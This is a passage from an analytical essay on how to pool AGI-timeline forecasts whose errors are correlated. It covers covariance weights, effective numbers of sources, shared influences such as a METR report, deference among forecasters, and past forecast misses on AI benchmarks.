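A scatter plot can show whether two sources' errors are correlated, with one source's error on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical. Each point is an occasion when both made a forecast. If the errors are unrelated and equally large, the points form a round cloud centred on zero. If the errors are positively correlated, the cloud stretches into an ellipse along the diagonal, where the two errors are equal.

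Two sources that agree on a wrong date have made the same error, so their errors lie on that diagonal. The point where both miss by one σ has a squared distance of 2 from the centre of the round cloud. In the stretched cloud the point hasn't moved, but it is less unusual because the cloud extends further in that direction, so the sources' agreement is weaker evidence against a shared error of that size. The point's squared Mahalanobis distance is now 2/(1+ρ), or 1.33 when ρ is 0.5. This equals the effective number for two sources, and the match holds for any number of sources.

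### Sources of unequal precision

Real sources differ in precision, and some pairs have more in common than others, so the general formula uses the covariance matrix. This is a square table with each source's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair in the other cells. The pooled precision, which is one over the pooled variance, is the sum of all the entries in this matrix's inverse.

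Two sources with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 provide a simple check. Their covariance matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its inverse has 1.33 on the diagonal and −0.67 elsewhere, and the four entries sum to 1.33, as before. The negative entries subtract the overlap between the sources. Without correlation, they would be zero and the precisions would add up, as they do in the density product.

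The inverse matrix also gives the weights that minimise the pooled variance. Each source's weight is the sum of its row divided by the sum of all the entries. When all sources are equally precise and equally correlated, the rows have equal sums, so the best pool is a plain average.

A plain average requires no matrix inversion. Diebold and colleagues prove that the simple formula holds for any mixture of variances and correlations, provided that σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ². They average over every possible group of a given size, so a particular small group may do better or worse than the formula implies, but the formula is exact for the full set of sources. It therefore remains valid when some sources resemble each other more than they resemble the rest, though such groups make the choice of weights matter more.

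### When a source gets a negative weight

With two sources, where σ₁ is the smaller log spread and σ₂ the larger, the best weight for the less precise source is

w₂ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on the numerator, which is negative when ρ exceeds σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of the smaller log spread to the larger.

Suppose one source has a median of 24 years and a log spread of 0.8, roughly matching the LEAP experts, and another has a median of 7 years and a log spread of 1.45, roughly matching Metaculus in August 2025. The ratio of the spreads is 0.55.

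| Error correlation | Weight on the wider source | Pooled median | Pooled log spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 18 years | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 20 years | 0.77 |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 24 years | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | −0.15 | 29 years | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | −0.62 | 51 years | 0.62 |

In the last row, one source's estimate is 7 years until AGI and the other's is 24, but the pooled estimate is 51 years, with less uncertainty than either. When the correlation is this high, the source with the wider distribution tends to have the same error as the narrower one, only larger. If the wider source gives a much earlier date, then most likely both dates are too early and the wider source's is further off, so the best estimate is later than both.

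This reasoning depends on knowing the correlation very accurately. Lista's *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) examines the same formula, which particle physicists use to combine the results of several experiments. The pooled uncertainty peaks when ρ equals σ₁/σ₂. Beyond that point, it falls as the correlation rises and becomes very sensitive to the value chosen. Lista warns that assuming a correlation of 1, which looks cautious, can therefore understate the uncertainty. In the example above, a correlation of 1 would shrink the pooled log spread to zero, which would mean that two vague forecasts together gave the exact date of AGI. Morrison and Schmittlein likewise note that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives "bizarre results" as the covariance matrix gets close to having no inverse.

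Economists have long records from which to estimate correlations, but they still struggle to estimate the best weights for combining forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that errors in estimating the supposedly optimal weights tend to be particularly large because the covariance matrix is so hard to estimate. In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) tested such weights on forecasts of US gross national product (GNP) from four major econometric models. They estimated the covariance matrix from the previous 20 quarters and compared the resulting pool with a plain average, for real and nominal GNP at four horizons each. The plain average had the smaller mean squared error in seven of the eight comparisons. In the worst case for the "optimal" pool, nominal GNP four quarters ahead, its error was 60% larger than the plain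 average's.

One remedy is to forbid negative weights. Genest and Gendron (1997), in *On Expert Use in Portfolio Management*, study an investor who divides money between two experts and can't give either a negative share. Once the correlation exceeds σ₁/σ₂, the investor does best by giving everything to the better expert. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) explains that forbidding negative weights amounts to shrinking some of the estimated covariances before calculating the weights, which is a sensible precaution when those estimates may be too high.

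The case for avoiding negative weights is even stronger for AGI. AGI has not arrived, so no source has a record of errors on this question that could be used to estimate a correlation, let alone to tell 0.7 from 0.9. The model of shared and private error also rules out negative weights. If the same shared error enters both forecasts in full, its variance can't exceed the total variance of the more precise source, which keeps ρ at or below σ₁/σ₂. A negative weight requires the shared error to affect the wider source more strongly. That could happen, for example if one group overreacts to news that another takes calmly, but moving a pooled date outside the range of its sources would require good evidence.

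In Clemen and Winkler's GNP test, weights chosen as if the errors were independent did about as well as the plain average. This supports ignoring correlation when choosing weights, but not when calculating how wide the pooled interval should be. A plain average of the two AGI sources above has a median of 13 years whether their errors are uncorrelated or have a correlation of 0.5, but its log spread is 0.83 in the first case and 0.99 in the second.

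### Other effective numbers

Several statistics go by the name "effective number", and they can give quite different answers for the same sources. One common alternative counts eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of the correlation matrix measures how much of the sources' combined variation follows one particular pattern of error. With four sources and a correlation of 0.5, the main pattern is for all four to miss in the same direction, and its eigenvalue is 2.5. In the other three patterns some sources err early while others err late, and each has an eigenvalue of 0.5. The count, also known as the participation ratio, is the squared sum of the eigenvalues (λ) divided by the sum of their squares:

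(Σλ)² / Σλ² = 4² / (2.5² + 3 × 0.5²) = 16/7 ≈ 2.29.

The precision-based formula gives 1.6 for the same four sources. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) shows why the eigenvalue count is different. That count can be written as n/(1 + (n−1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between pairs of sources. Squaring a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25, which halves the measured overlap and raises the ceiling on the effective number of sources from 2 to 4.

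The eigenvalue count measures how many different ways the sources can be wrong, which is useful for judging a panel's diversity. The width of a pooled interval depends instead on how much averaging reduces the error, which the precision-based count measures. In a plain average of equally precise sources, the error patterns in which some sources are early and others late cancel out, leaving only the pattern in which all miss in the same direction. The eigenvalue count also includes the patterns that cancel. Using 2.29 instead of 1.6 would give the four sources a pooled log spread of 0.53 when it should be 0.63.

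Squaring also discards the sign of a correlation. Two sources have an eigenvalue count of 1.6 whether their correlation is 0.5 or −0.5. But their average is as accurate as that of 1.33 independent sources if the correlation is 0.5, and of four if it is −0.5.

Dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue alone avoids this fault. Kohli used this method to check the estimate of 2.18 judges and got 2.16. When all the correlations are equal and positive, the largest eigenvalue belongs to the pattern in which all the judges err together, and the method matches the precision-based formula exactly.

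Li and colleagues measured how much the choice of count matters, using 32 language models on three tasks similar to Kohli's. They found that the panels were equivalent to 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5 independent human judgements when matched on diversity, but only 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 when matched on the error of their averaged answers. They also constructed a case with four equally accurate judges in which the eigenvalue count rises by 14% while the squared error of the average rises by 25%. A panel chosen for its high count could therefore give a less accurate average.

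## What AGI forecasters have in common

Two forecasts have correlated errors when something pushes both away from the true date in the same direction. The most basic cause is that some future events would throw off every AGI forecast at once. Forecasters also study the same data, borrow one another's conclusions and sometimes belong to the same groups.

### Events nobody can foresee

A survey respondent and a superforecaster who have never met, have read nothing in common and use different methods can still be wrong for the same reason. If a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips for five years, for example, both of their AGI dates will probably turn out too early.

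A ban on training more powerful systems would have the same effect, and some forecasters are asking for something close to one. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, then call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if there is a pause, anyone who treats it as an ordinary prediction will be wrong by roughly the length of the pause. Mowshowitz also points out that joint action by companies or governments would push the dates back. Alarming forecasts could turn out wrong partly because they helped bring about a pause.

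Allowing for such an event doesn't remove the shared error. Suppose AGI is 15 years away without a ban and 30 years away with one, and the chance of a ban is 20%. A forecaster who knows all this and averages on the logarithmic scale will say 17.2 years, which is 15% too long if there is no ban and 43% too short if there is one. Every other forecaster who knows the same things and averages the same way will make the same error.

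The variance of this shared error is 0.2 × 0.8 × (ln 2)², or about 0.077. A source with a log spread of 0.8 has a total variance of 0.64, so the possible ban accounts for 12% of it. Even if the sources' other errors were unrelated, ρ would be 0.12 and the effective number of sources could not exceed about eight. A 20% chance of a technical obstacle that triples the wait would, by itself, account for 30% of the variance and limit the effective number to about three. These probabilities are illustrative, but ρ can't be near zero unless every event of this kind is very unlikely or has little effect.

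Technical obstacles may not affect all the sources equally, because the sources define AGI differently. If robotics stalls, AGI will come late by the Metaculus definition, which requires general robotic skill. AGI as LEAP defines it might not be delayed, because that definition covers only non-physical work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that people who expect a long wait often argue that a shortage of training data in fields outside AI research will hold AI back. Such a shortage would delay a system that can do every white-collar job, but not necessarily one that can do AI research. The effects of wars and bans would vary less between definitions.

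### One report, many revisions

Forecasters who never communicate may still read the same report. In November 2026 that report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gave general readers the headline figure the same day.

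Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They work at the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development. They name the METR report as the biggest of many influences on their move to 2027, and calculate from it that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

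They then checked the new date by several methods. Most of the results fell between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their main model gave February 2027. The methods share inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The main model's result comes from keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate. Two other methods use staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and another extends a graph Anthropic published of how far it has automated its research.

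The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change of mind three days later in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cites the METR report first, then OpenAI's account of its researchers' growing use of AI and Anthropic's figures on automation. According to Anthropic, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

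Patel's other main reason is AI's results in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research rewards the same persistence and wide knowledge, because companies care much more about whether a training method works than about the theory behind it. Todd cited the same prize problem as evidence that AI researchers' forecasts are too slow. If success on problems with checkable answers is a poor guide to the rest of research, anyone who moved their AGI dates earlier because of it will be too early.

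Anthropic's automation figures have spread in the same way. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Todd, who extrapolates the company's internal data to near-full automation by the end of 2027 and remarks that this agrees with other methods. The AI Futures Project's extrapolation of Anthropic's graph also gives late 2027. The agreement shows that both did the extrapolation competently, but both dates are wrong if Anthropic has misjudged how much of its research Claude leads.

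Some forecasters gave the METR report more weight than others. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a strong shift towards earlier dates but is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research. Mowshowitz revised only slightly, on the grounds that the companies had been saying the same thing for months. A person who has already read the report learns nothing new about Anthropic from others' revisions, but does learn how several informed people interpret the evidence.

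### What everyone who relied on it would inherit

Outsiders have little chance of catching a mistake in the report. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the published estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A milestone two years away at the old pace would be one year away at double the pace, but about 17 months away at 1.4 times. If 1.4 is right, everyone who assumed a doubling would be too early by the same five months.

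Tadepalli thinks people have been too quick to credit AI with the doubled pace. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but not in that used for experiments. Anthropic had good reason to expand its experiments as its researchers became more productive. If it did, AI's own contribution is smaller than METR supposed, and forecasts that rely on AI speeding up its own development are too early, even if the doubled pace is real.

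Tadepalli also describes how a weak figure spread. Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions in informal polls to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speed-up reached a factor of 12 in October. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but two explainers of the report, one by Tadepalli and one by Ajeya Cotra of METR, used the figure to show that AI's help could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli has since concluded that such large speed-ups are implausible. A survey of OpenAI's researchers, who said what they would give up to keep their best AI models, implies a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who read both explainers in early November would have seen two analysts reach the same conclusion using the same polls.

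Forecasters may also have shared an error before the report. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The AI Futures Project was surprised too. If METR's estimate is about right, they all erred in the same direction by expecting too little acceleration. If Tadepalli is right, some of them may now share the opposite error of expecting too much.

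METR was influencing forecasters before November. Its time-horizon benchmark measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that an AI completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) used it to judge that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called it the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Newer time-horizon data was one reason Kokotajlo moved his forecast for that date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

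Errors in the benchmark would therefore affect several forecasts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling. Five months matters for a milestone forecast for 2028 but hardly matters for one forecast for 2050. An error in the doubling time would be more serious because it would lengthen or shorten the whole time to the milestone. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

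The larger risk is probably in how forecasters use the benchmark. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would be long enough to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be. They have added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue. This is a good way to lower the correlation between methods, although the speed-up figures have the problems Tadepalli describes.

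### Borrowed dates

A forecaster can also adopt someone else's conclusion. In October 2022 a forum post, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, argued that people were treating one another's dates as independent when everything they knew might come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". They would then become overconfident by taking each repetition of the same views for new evidence.

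The post described a suspicion and advertised a survey to test it. The survey asked respondents which people they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Anyone could answer, and 91 users of the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum did. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" model was then the best-known forecast of its kind. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. A second group followed, also well ahead of the rest:

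- Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, who had suggested running the survey
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI
- Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where Cotra also worked

The analysts tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which hardly changed the results. They also tried counting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors model as one cluster, because all four relied on similar assumptions.

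The survey probably understates deference. Respondents who named themselves may have absorbed their views from the people around them, and in these circles having one's own view is more respectable than borrowing one. But the survey is very weak evidence about forecasters in general. The sample was small and self-selected, and respondents had just read a post about deference. The thousands of AI researchers who answer the AI Impacts surveys may never have heard of Cotra. The result also dates from before ChatGPT, when far fewer people published AGI forecasts.

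Forecasters still defer to one another, though the evidence from 2026 is anecdotal. In an interview with Patel published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance, within a year, of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already moving to earlier dates, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the interview moved him further. He gave Christiano's words considerable weight because of who was speaking. He may well be right to do so, but a pool that included both of them would count part of Christiano's judgement twice.

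It is not always clear what counts as deference. In the comments under the 2022 post, its author said that accepting an argument because it is persuasive doesn't count. A reader warned that people often think they are weighing technical reasons when they are really trusting whoever gave them. The reader added that those reasons are already filtered, since the person giving them may leave out the counterarguments. The distinction makes little difference for pooling, because if an argument is wrong, its error will affect the forecasts of both the people it persuaded and those who simply copied its author's date.

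Another commenter remembered more than a dozen people saying in 2018 that AI was about to reach a certain capability, because smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter asked some of those trusted people and traced the prediction to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. It came true about a year later. Believing Hassabis was sensible in that case, but the dozen forecasts still amounted to only one independent forecast.

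### The same people and the same numbers

The source families also share members. LEAP alone includes AI scientists, industry leaders and superforecasters, who belong to three of the four families. Its experts and superforecasters get separate rows in a table of forecasts, but they answered the same questions in the same three weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project has also forecast with Samotsvety. Christiano has joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke to Patel in a private capacity. Cotra now works at METR. In his essay, Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for help with research and writing.

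Epoch AI's 2023 aggregate shows how this can affect a pool. Three of its ten sources came from two colleagues, Cotra and Karnofsky.

A few shared members hardly matter when groups are large. Suppose everyone's private errors are equally large and unrelated. If two panels of ten people share two members, the private errors of the panel averages have a correlation of 2/10, or 0.2. If two surveys of a thousand people share 20 members, the correlation is 0.02. Averaging within each panel has also already reduced the private part of the error. The errors of two panels that share no members can be much more correlated if everyone on them has read the same report.

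Some AGI forecasts repeat others or draw on the same evidence, so a long list of forecasts can contain far fewer separate judgements. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours and Longterm Wiki both gave medians copied from the Metaculus community forecast, about a month apart. Traders in Manifold's copy of the question can look up the Metaculus date before they bet. Metaculus users can read the researcher surveys before they forecast, although it is unclear how many do. The AI Futures Project's checks on its 2027 date include a simple model by Davidson, who was revising his views based on the same METR report.

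### When moving together is no fault

One objection is that forecasters should revise their estimates when strong new evidence appears, and if that evidence is sound, they should all move in the same direction. A panel would not be more trustworthy if half its members ignored the METR report.

The objection is correct about forecasts, but the effective number of sources depends on whether their errors are the same. If a superhuman AI researcher does arrive in 2027, everyone who moved their forecast towards that date in November will have become more accurate, but they may still share their remaining errors. Sound evidence that everyone shares improves each source without increasing the effective number of sources.

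Suppose four forecasters each have a log spread of 0.8, or a precision (one over the variance) of 1.56. Half of each forecaster's precision comes from evidence that only that forecaster has seen, and half from evidence that all four share. If they weigh all evidence in proportion to its precision, the correlation between any two forecasters' errors equals the shared fraction of their precision, which is 0.5. Each forecaster then reads a sound new report with a precision of 0.78, half of what each had before. They might all read the same report, or each might read a different one, written by investigators who worked separately.

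| | Log spread of each source | Error correlation | Effective number | Log spread of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| All four read one report | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.57 |
| Each reads a separate report | 0.65 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.46 |

In both cases, each forecaster improves by the same amount, and the average improves too. But when the four share a single report, they are equivalent to fewer independent sources than before, because they now have more of their knowledge in common. When each has a separate report, they are equivalent to more.

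The calculation assumes that the report has no hidden flaw. In this example, each forecaster gives the report a third of the total weight. If a flaw halves the wait the report implies, every forecast will be about 21% too short, and averaging more forecasts won't reduce that error.

Disagreement between forecasters does not show that they are independent. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. The two know much the same facts and interpret them differently, so neither has just copied the other. But a ten-year worldwide AI ban that began tomorrow would probably make both forecasts too early, shifting their errors in the same direction even though the two still disagreed.

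## How correlated forecasters' errors are where outcomes are known

Many of the people who forecast AGI have also forecast benchmark scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared such forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also expected progress to be slower than it was, though by a smaller margin, and company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. LEAP's own reports support most of the figures.

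| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | LEAP experts 31%, public 27% | About 40% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2030 | LEAP experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | LEAP experts 14% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
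| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $105 billion by August 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers about 2054 | September 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts that LEAP's members made in summer 2025, when the best AI score was 19%. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a score above 41.3% by the end of that year, so the actual 40% was high but unremarkable. The rise to more than 93% by September 2026 was much more surprising, because the median expert had given only a 25% chance of exceeding that level by the end of 2030.

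Some of that rise may come from the benchmark itself. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that correcting the errors raised scores across the board. Fixing a faulty answer key makes every forecaster look too pessimistic, which is a small example of shared error.

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was probably more accurate than Todd thinks. The article treats 32% as a forecast for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked only about 2025, 2027 and 2030. If the 32% was for 2025, it was eight points too low rather than more than 60.

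LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. This apparently enormous miss was measured on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, as a reader's comment under the post points out. Each extra problem solved adds almost seven points to the score.

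METR's 80% time horizon is stricter than its usual benchmark because the AI must succeed four times out of five instead of half the time. LEAP asked about it in April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly matched the experts' and superforecasters' medians. Todd had forecast six hours, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

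*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of 2026. This slightly overstates the total, because Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud providers, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Still, the August figure was already above the $90 billion that the superforecasters had predicted for December.

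### The mathematics miss

The researchers who gave the 2054 date expected a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was under two. Fortune (2026) reported that AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 and settled the Jacobian conjecture in July.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in LEAP between 18 August and 15 September 2025. Its *Wave 2* (2025) report puts the experts' median probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% in about 2037, which implies a wait of 12 years. The actual wait was one year. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts'.

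The survey respondents therefore overestimated the wait by a factor of about 17 and the LEAP experts by a factor of about 12. The two groups were asked nine months apart and in different formats, yet they shared nearly all of their error. The question's wording explains part of the LEAP experts' error. Many of the more sceptical panelists argued that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so they considered 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI could do.

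Forecasters on Metaculus were less pessimistic, though still late. For the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), their median was December 2035, with more than a quarter of the probability before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and the question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so it will resolve later than the solution is found.

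### Forecasters who did not share the miss

One group forecast benchmark scores well. The 421 mostly junior AI professionals in the survey that Epoch AI analysed forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% for the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. They overestimated AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software fixes (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and underestimated it on the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual).

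But the same people underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even the *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd adds that overall progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

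Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. A forecaster can therefore underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks without underestimating its effect on the economy. The LEAP definition of AGI lies somewhere between benchmark performance and economic effect.

### The 2022 tournament

An older set of forecasts shows a similar pattern. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. These are the superforecasters who gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group had given to the AI advances that later occurred.

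| Achievement | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the superforecasters' probabilities had been correct and these four achievements unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. If the four had shared a single cause, so that the least likely one could happen only if the other three did too, the chance would have been 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The second figure better measures how surprising the outcome was, since general progress in language models drove all four.

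The same two groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, by factors of 32 and 60. The two groups erred in the same direction within each subject, but that direction varied by subject, so they do not simply underestimate technology.

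The tournament is also evidence against a ρ close to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Pooling can produce this gain only if people's errors are partly independent, so that some cancel. Even so, the median did no better than an algorithm that extended the existing trend.

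Discussion may have removed some of that private error. Participants worked in teams and read one another's arguments for four months. Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the standard deviation of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament. If half of each person's error variance was shared at the start, and discussion brought their forecasts closer together without making the group more accurate, ρ would have risen from 0.5 to about 0.73. The AI experts' standard deviation grew by 35%, but there were only nine of them.

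### Why one-sided misses give no precise ρ

In the model of shared and private error, averaging a large group's forecasts leaves only the shared error. We can therefore roughly estimate ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, by dividing the squared error of the group's average by the average squared error of its members.

On the FrontierMath question for the end of 2025, the middle half of the experts' central forecasts ran from 27.3% to 37.5%. That suggests a standard deviation of about 7.6 points. The median forecast of 31% was 9.7 points too low, so

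ρ ≈ 9.7² / (9.7² + 7.6²) ≈ 0.62.

For groups rather than individual experts, one can treat the average miss as shared error and the differences between groups as private error, with a small correction because the private errors of two or three groups do not fully cancel. The LEAP experts' median was 9.7 points too low and the public's 13.7, which gives a ρ of 0.94. Adding the survey group that missed by 0.7 points lowers ρ to 0.53.

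An estimate that falls this far when one group joins is unreliable. It also comes from a single question, which gives only one draw of the shared error. If AI companies had made slower progress in late 2025 and the score had ended at 31%, the same formula would have given a ρ of zero for the same experts.

More questions would help if they were unrelated, but four would be far too few, since a correlation of 0.5 measured on four unrelated questions has a 95% confidence interval from −0.89 to 0.99. The questions here are also closely related. Epoch AI notes that models that do well on one of these benchmarks tend to do well on the others, and better models also bring in more revenue. Todd traces many of the low forecasts to a single uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell between the old trend and the new one. The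 faster trend continued, so anyone who had forecast between the two was too low on every question.

A run of misses in one direction may also reflect a constant bias, which is different from a correlation. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting each source's average error, so if two sources are always exactly 20% too late, there is no variation left to correlate. Anyone who knew about the bias could remove it by shortening both forecasts.

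Nobody knows the bias in AGI forecasts, and an unknown bias damages a pool like any other shared error. Suppose two sources both overestimate waits by an average of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, which makes them about 65% too long. Each source's errors vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between the two sources' errors is 0.2. The bias contributes 0.25 to each source's mean squared error, and the remaining variation adds another 0.25, of which 0.05 is shared. The two sources therefore share 0.30 out of 0.50, and someone who did not know about the bias should pool them as if ρ were 0.6.

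The bias measured on past AI questions can't reliably be used to correct AGI dates, because the green-technology results show that a group's bias can reverse from one subject to the next, and because forecasters learn. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts after correcting two mistakes at the end of 2025. Superforecasters, the slowest group in Todd's scoring, are no longer always the most cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute found that their median date in spring 2026 for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, two years before the experts'.

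They were also the most optimistic group about AI's skill at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives 2028 as their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading systems had drawn level by July 2026. Parity does not settle when AI will beat them, but even their date, the earliest of any group's, may prove too late.

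The company leaders' opposite bias does not make their errors negatively correlated with everyone else's. A long stall in progress would shift both groups' errors in the same direction, as it would Erdil's and Kokotajlo's. A negative correlation would require a surprise that made one group's dates too early and the other's too late.

### Correlations measured in other fields

Panels that answer dozens of questions with known answers give much better estimates. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 such panels with 698 experts in all. Each expert gave a central estimate and a 90% range for quantities in their own field, such as the volume of a volcanic eruption. The analysis covers 586 quantities with known values and more than 10,000 individual forecasts.

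Cooke recorded where the true value fell in each expert's probability distribution. A true value at the 90th percentile means the expert guessed too low, and one at the 10th means the expert guessed too high. Percentiles cannot exceed 100, so no single miss can dominate the comparison. Raw errors would have worked poorly because a few were very large, including one panel's average that was wrong by eight orders of magnitude.

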